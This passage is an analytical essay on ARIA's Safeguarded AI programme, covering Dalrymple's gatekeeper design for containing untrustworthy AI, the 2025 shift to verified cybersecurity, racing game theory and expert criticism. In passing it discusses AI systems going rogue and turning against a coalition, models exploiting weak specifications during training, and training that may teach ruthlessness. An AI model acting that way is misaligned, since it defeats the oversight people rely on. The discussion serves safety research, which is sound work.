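Lower prices alone help less with proofs about a policy acting in a world model. If each additional on-off variable doubles the work, making proofs a hundred times cheaper allows only six or seven more variables. AI could help much more by finding a better abstraction, or the right assumptions for splitting a system into parts, and a verifier could check its suggestions. But the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 contain programs and theorems, so they don't measure how well AI does this for controllers in physical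 systems.

AI could prove that a coarse world model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one, but it can't prove that the detailed model matches the real plant, because that takes measurements. People would also have to read the definitions, and they already struggle to keep up. In 2026 an AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding the Lean statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

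In that case, the proof is good evidence that the statement is right, because if someone had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the AI could not have proved it. In a safety specification, by contrast, leaving a poison off the list of contaminants makes the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof provides no evidence that the list is complete.

Cheap proofs can still help people explore what a specification implies. Residents could ask an AI to prove that, under the water clause, no household goes without water for more than three days. The attempt would fail, and a counterexample would show them the 100 households that the clause leaves out. If the proofs cost about as much as those for contest programs, residents could ask hundreds of questions at a dollar or two each, but they would still have to think of the questions.

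## The record of the Safeguarded AI programme and the judgements of experts

The AI progress that made proofs easier to produce also changed Safeguarded AI, the main public attempt to carry out Dalrymple's idea. ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, runs the £59 million programme, which began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director and ends in late 2027. ARIA has cancelled the programme's machine-learning work, dropped a plan to put verified controllers into industry, and redirected the programme towards cybersecurity. Nora Ammann now directs it and Dalrymple advises.

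### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis proposed building a "gatekeeper", a system that works out the consequences of an AI agent's actions and lets the agent operate only within agreed limits. To build it, some powerful AI models would help people write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a list of safety requirements, while others would search for proofs. A special training process would turn another AI model into a neural network that does one job and is easy to verify.

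At the town waterworks, for example, the gatekeeper would require a proof that the probability of a bad day within 30 days is at most 0.001 before letting an AI controller run the pumps. It could also keep checking during operation and switch to a more cautious backup controller whenever it could not verify the main controller's next action.

Dalrymple divided the work into three areas, each aimed at an objection he expected:

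| Area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Software that lets experts on power grids or epidemics write models and specifications without being mathematicians |
| Machine learning | A provably safe AI system could not compete economically | A controller for an important system that has proven safety bounds and beats uncertified controllers in simulation |
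| Applications | Nobody would use such systems even if they existed | An organization that runs one in production |

The programme had to succeed in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA set aside £18 million for machine learning, about 30% of the total. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase of work on applications and planned £8.4 million for a second.

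Even this plan was less strict than the 2022 proposal. After public feedback, Dalrymple widened the machine-learning work to include risk estimates that are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation. If the computation stops after a week, the estimate can be 0.0005 when the true risk is 0.002, an error that a sound verifier cannot make.

### How research would change the politics

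Dalrymple also argued that companies and governments could rationally accept the gatekeeper, and agree to use very capable AI only with quantitative guarantees, if the necessary research took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems earned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would earn in the meantime. He put the perceived figures in 2024 at 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would change them to 13 years and 6%.

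An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Two developers can each race to build unconstrained AI or wait for the safe method. Winning the race is worth 100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the other gets nothing. If both wait, each gets 40. Any race may end in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Racing alone | Both race | Both wait |
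|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 40 |
| 30% | 70 | 35 | 40 |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 40 |

At a risk of 70%, the developers face a stag hunt, in which a developer who trusts the other to wait does best by waiting too. At 30%, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off waiting but each gains by racing, whatever the other does. At 10%, both prefer the race to a joint pause.

Dalrymple wanted the programme to raise the payoff from waiting. Suppose the risk is 70% but the payoff from waiting is only 10, because the research takes decades and earns little. Both developers then prefer to race. Raising the payoff to 40 makes an agreement possible, but if the developers perceive a lower risk, it can become impossible again.

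Dalrymple thinks this is roughly what has happened. He told The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that people's estimates of the risk had been falling since about 2024, and that some companies and governments would now rather race than have everyone slow down. He also cited a late-2025 Reuters report on a huge Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. He thinks that, whether or not the effort succeeds, China's leaders have enough reason to believe in it that they would not agree to a pause.

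### The change of course in November 2025

ARIA had planned to give the £18 million for machine learning to a single non-profit organization, and had funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. It stopped the competition shortly before the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he had come to think he would probably choose none of the teams. Each of the last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations, and he thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the winner was supposed to build. When ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping the competition immediately, he quickly agreed.

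This forecast has held up well for proofs. Within a year, general-purpose models not trained for the programme could prove whole benchmarks of programs correct. But the cancelled work also included methods for training controllers that are easy to verify, and better general models don't automatically provide those. The published controllers with complete proofs still have only a handful of state variables. The programme has therefore produced no answer yet to the objection that provably safe AI could not compete. Its cancellation isn't evidence for the objection either, because ARIA stopped before anyone had tried the main work.

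Ammann's 2026 thesis gives a second reason for the change. International agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The £18 million went to the tools, which ARIA now wants to use for software, computer hardware and scientific models as well as physical control systems.

ARIA later dropped the second phase of the applications work, which was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general chat interface. ARIA explains that the plan assumed the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and that this assumption had proved wrong.

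### Eight cybersecurity projects

The programme now focuses on software that attackers are likely to target. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires but now often use the internet. In November 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for these connections. An earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, set a precedent by protecting a helicopter with the seL4 kernel. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

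ARIA (2026) argues that even if verification stops only cyberattacks, defenders can concentrate their limited resources on other threats. SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* compares the effort it envisages to the worldwide repair of software before the year 2000. By late November 2026 ARIA had put £22 million into eight projects, including one on code used in millions of Android devices. Further teams can apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks what they build.

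The eight projects receive £2.75 million each on average. At seL4's cost of $362 per line, that would pay for roughly 10,000 verified lines, about as many as seL4 has. If a team verified several times as much code of similar difficulty, that would be good evidence that AI has made this kind of work cheaper. It would be much weaker evidence for the 2022 proposal, because a firewall's specification mostly concerns data inside computers and doesn't require a model of something like a town.

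Dalrymple also sees a use for the tools in training AI. Companies need hard training tasks, and a proof checker is more difficult to cheat than a set of tests because a program has to be correct in every case. This works only if the specifications are good, since a model in training could learn to exploit weak ones.

### What the theory and application teams have produced

The programme's main theoretical product is a document of about 300 pages that defines formal languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. Ammann compares its most ambitious form to the relational model that Edgar Codd published in 1970, which most business databases still use. The mathematician John Baez wrote in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that the document was due by September 2026. On 24 September, ARIA still called it an "intended output", and there was no sign of a published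 version by early December. A delay of a few months would not be unusual for such a document, but it leaves less time to build software on it before the programme ends.

Baez also reported that ARIA had cut all but a few of the theory teams off from the main project and left them free to pursue their own ideas, though he warned that, as an outsider, he might have details wrong. ARIA's August 2026 list has 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. The closed projects include Vanessa Kosoy's, although a project can close because it has finished. One published result is Capucci and Myers's rule for combining proofs about the parts of a system.

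The programme's own proof software, Kolm, is a database that many AI agents can work on at once. It checks each piece of a proof as an agent adds it. Dalrymple wants Kolm to accept proofs that Lean has checked, and he wants Lean users to be able to use Kolm. In his 2026 interview he said that the code was on GitHub but "very, very early", and there was no sign of a finished release by December. He still expected useful modelling tools by the end of 2027.

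The applications work began with nine teams, two of them led by Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had invited proposals on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, among other fields. On the programme's main page, ARIA describes only one team's results in any detail, those of SAILS, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified promising uses for safeguarded AI. It is now working with companies to build and test products.

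The software company HASH leads SAILS. HASH has released a database engine and a query language that resemble parts of what ARIA wants, but it had already been working on that technology for years. It says it hopes to add probabilistic safety proofs.

These are reasonable results for a first phase in which teams only had to find out what users needed and draft models by hand. Deployment was planned for the second phase. Without deployment, the programme has not yet shown that a company would run a controller because it comes with a proof, and energy and clinical trials are again only possible future applications.

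### Dalrymple's position in 2026

Dalrymple now describes the aim as proving properties of what an AI produces, not proving that the AI itself is safe. The AI may be untrustworthy, so people would keep it contained and use only the products that come with proofs. A product might be a program, an engineering design or a small neural network with one job.

Dalrymple still considers the original plan technically feasible. In 2022 he estimated that it would take five to ten years, and he recalls the AI researcher Connor Leahy saying 30 to 60. His estimate would mean finishing between 2027 and 2032, which he now calls too late because a strategy for preventing dangerous superintelligence would already have to be ready. Faster AI progress has made the proofs easier to produce but has also shortened the time left to use them.

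His technical argument is that people already know most of the science a model of critical infrastructure needs, even if much of it is not yet in a form that computers can use. For centuries, he says, the correct scientific explanation has usually turned out to be fairly short, and physicists have tested their theories at energies and distances far beyond anything that affects a power grid. Thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists would audit the model with help from AI.

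If each scientist cost £100,000 a year, 10,000 of them would cost £1 billion a year and 100,000 would cost £10 billion, more than the Large Hadron Collider cost to build. So his earlier claim that the modelling would be cheaper than the collider holds only near the low end of his range, or if AI does most of the auditing. The argument from simplicity is also much stronger for a power grid than for human biology or behavior, where short theories leave out most of what matters.

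He estimates that 5% to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify so tightly that only one answer is correct. In an economy the size of Britain's, about £3 trillion a year, that would be £150 billion to £360 billion. He gives no breakdown, so the figure is best read as an informed guess, and it holds only if people have time to write all the specifications. The low end matches the 5% in his 2024 thesis, but that 5% was a share of the value of unconstrained AI, not of GDP. If unconstrained AI added twice today's GDP, the same tasks would amount to only 2.5% to 6% of that value, unless AI also made them more valuable.

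Despite his political conclusion, he now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%, down from over 70% in 2022. The main reason, which is unrelated to formal verification, is that he has become convinced that there are moral truths and that recent AI models are getting better at perceiving them. He bases this largely on long philosophical conversations with each new model. He calls the evidence "radically empirical" and admits that he can't pass it on to anyone else.

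He also cites research in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated ways, such as praising Hitler. He reasons that if bad traits come together, good ones probably do too, and that companies will avoid training methods that produce untrustworthy products. This reasoning can at least be tested, but he couldn't tell from his conversations whether a model is wise or has only learned to sound wise.

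Dalrymple expects some AI systems to go rogue and hopes that a coalition of good ones will contain the damage. The proof tools would let its members show each other that their software and agreements are sound. He gives the example of 20 AIs working together, each with a one in 1,000 chance per day of turning against the others. If the failures are independent, the chance that most of them do so on the same day is about 2 in 10^28. If all 20 share a flaw that the same situation triggers, that chance rises to one in 1,000 per day, or about 31% over a year.

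Dalrymple thinks that giving the AIs different instructions would probably make them diverse enough, and that using models from different companies would help further. But he suspects that one of Anthropic's training methods has taught its Claude models to treat simulations as games in which ruthlessness is fine. All copies of a model would share a habit like that.

The tools can be useful even if this optimism is wrong. Ammann's thesis leaves open whether leading models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". Ammann also notes that how much help people can get from AI depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. Two other questions left open are whether to fund more applications in 2027 and who will maintain the tools afterwards.

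### The robot factory

The most detailed criticism comes from the reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's 2023 explanation who doubted that anyone could prove even a robot factory safe if a superhuman AI had designed it. The reviewer also asked how the plan would handle household robots and ordinary software. The answer matters because, as the reviewer understood the plan, people could not use it to automate safety research, so they might have to live with its limits for a long time.

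Dalrymple gave a partial answer in his 2026 interview, although he was not replying to the reviewer. He describes an AI-managed factory that makes protective masks for use in a pandemic. The proof only has to show that the factory makes masks and not, for instance, drones, which is a much smaller specification than one requiring every consequence of the factory to be good. The smaller specification is enough because a mask doesn't do anything by itself once it leaves the factory. A robot does, so a proof about the robot factory would also need a proof about each robot's controller, in whatever homes or streets the robot ends up. Narrow products such as masks can therefore avoid the objection, but it still applies to robots, the product the reviewer chose.

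The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had a related doubt. He accepted that Amazon can prove that one customer's program can't break into another's, but didn't see how a lot of small guarantees like that would add up to safety for society. Dalrymple answered that cyberattacks are now the main way a rogue AI could do harm, and that software, unlike most other targets, can be fully defended. This is a good argument for ARIA's new priorities, but it applies less well to persuasion or to harm done through valid commands.

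Experts also disagree about the plan's demands on AI companies and its political feasibility. Kolly and Segerie warned in 2023 that the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year while someone completed the plan. Their roadmap, which came mostly from Dalrymple, had the companies jointly committing to the work by 2025, or 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium following by 2029. They called the companies' commitment the critical step, but Dalrymple no longer expects the kind of coordination it required. The researcher Nate Soares doubted the technical side but credited Dalrymple with the "rare position of having technical hopes plus a plan that is maybe feasible". Dalrymple now holds nearly the opposite view, that the technical work is more feasible than the coordination.

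People inside the programme tend to be more hopeful. One participant, in a comment on Baez's *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), thought this kind of AI work had a realistic chance of changing things for the better fairly soon. Participants know the work best, but they may have joined because they were already hopeful. Informed people's estimates range from five years to 60, so their opinions can't settle whether the plan would work, but they are more useful for showing where people disagree. The reviewer expects failure in the world model and the proofs, while Dalrymple expects it in the negotiations.

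Experiments could narrow the technical part of this dispute. The reviewer wanted small prototypes that tested the most doubtful steps, and expected them to fail. One of the explanation's two authors still admired the plan, but wrote in a later review that the lack of prototypes was their main reason for not recommending such approaches to policymakers. The 2023 roadmap had proposed starting with an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a toy version of the theory in a video game. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year did not know what this meant, and reported that Kosoy couldn't guess either. Another reader took it to mean a demonstration of the gatekeeper inside a game, and later pointed out that ARIA had asked for one in a funding call. The nearest published equivalent may be the infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built in 2026, which chooses between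 two arms of a slot machine.
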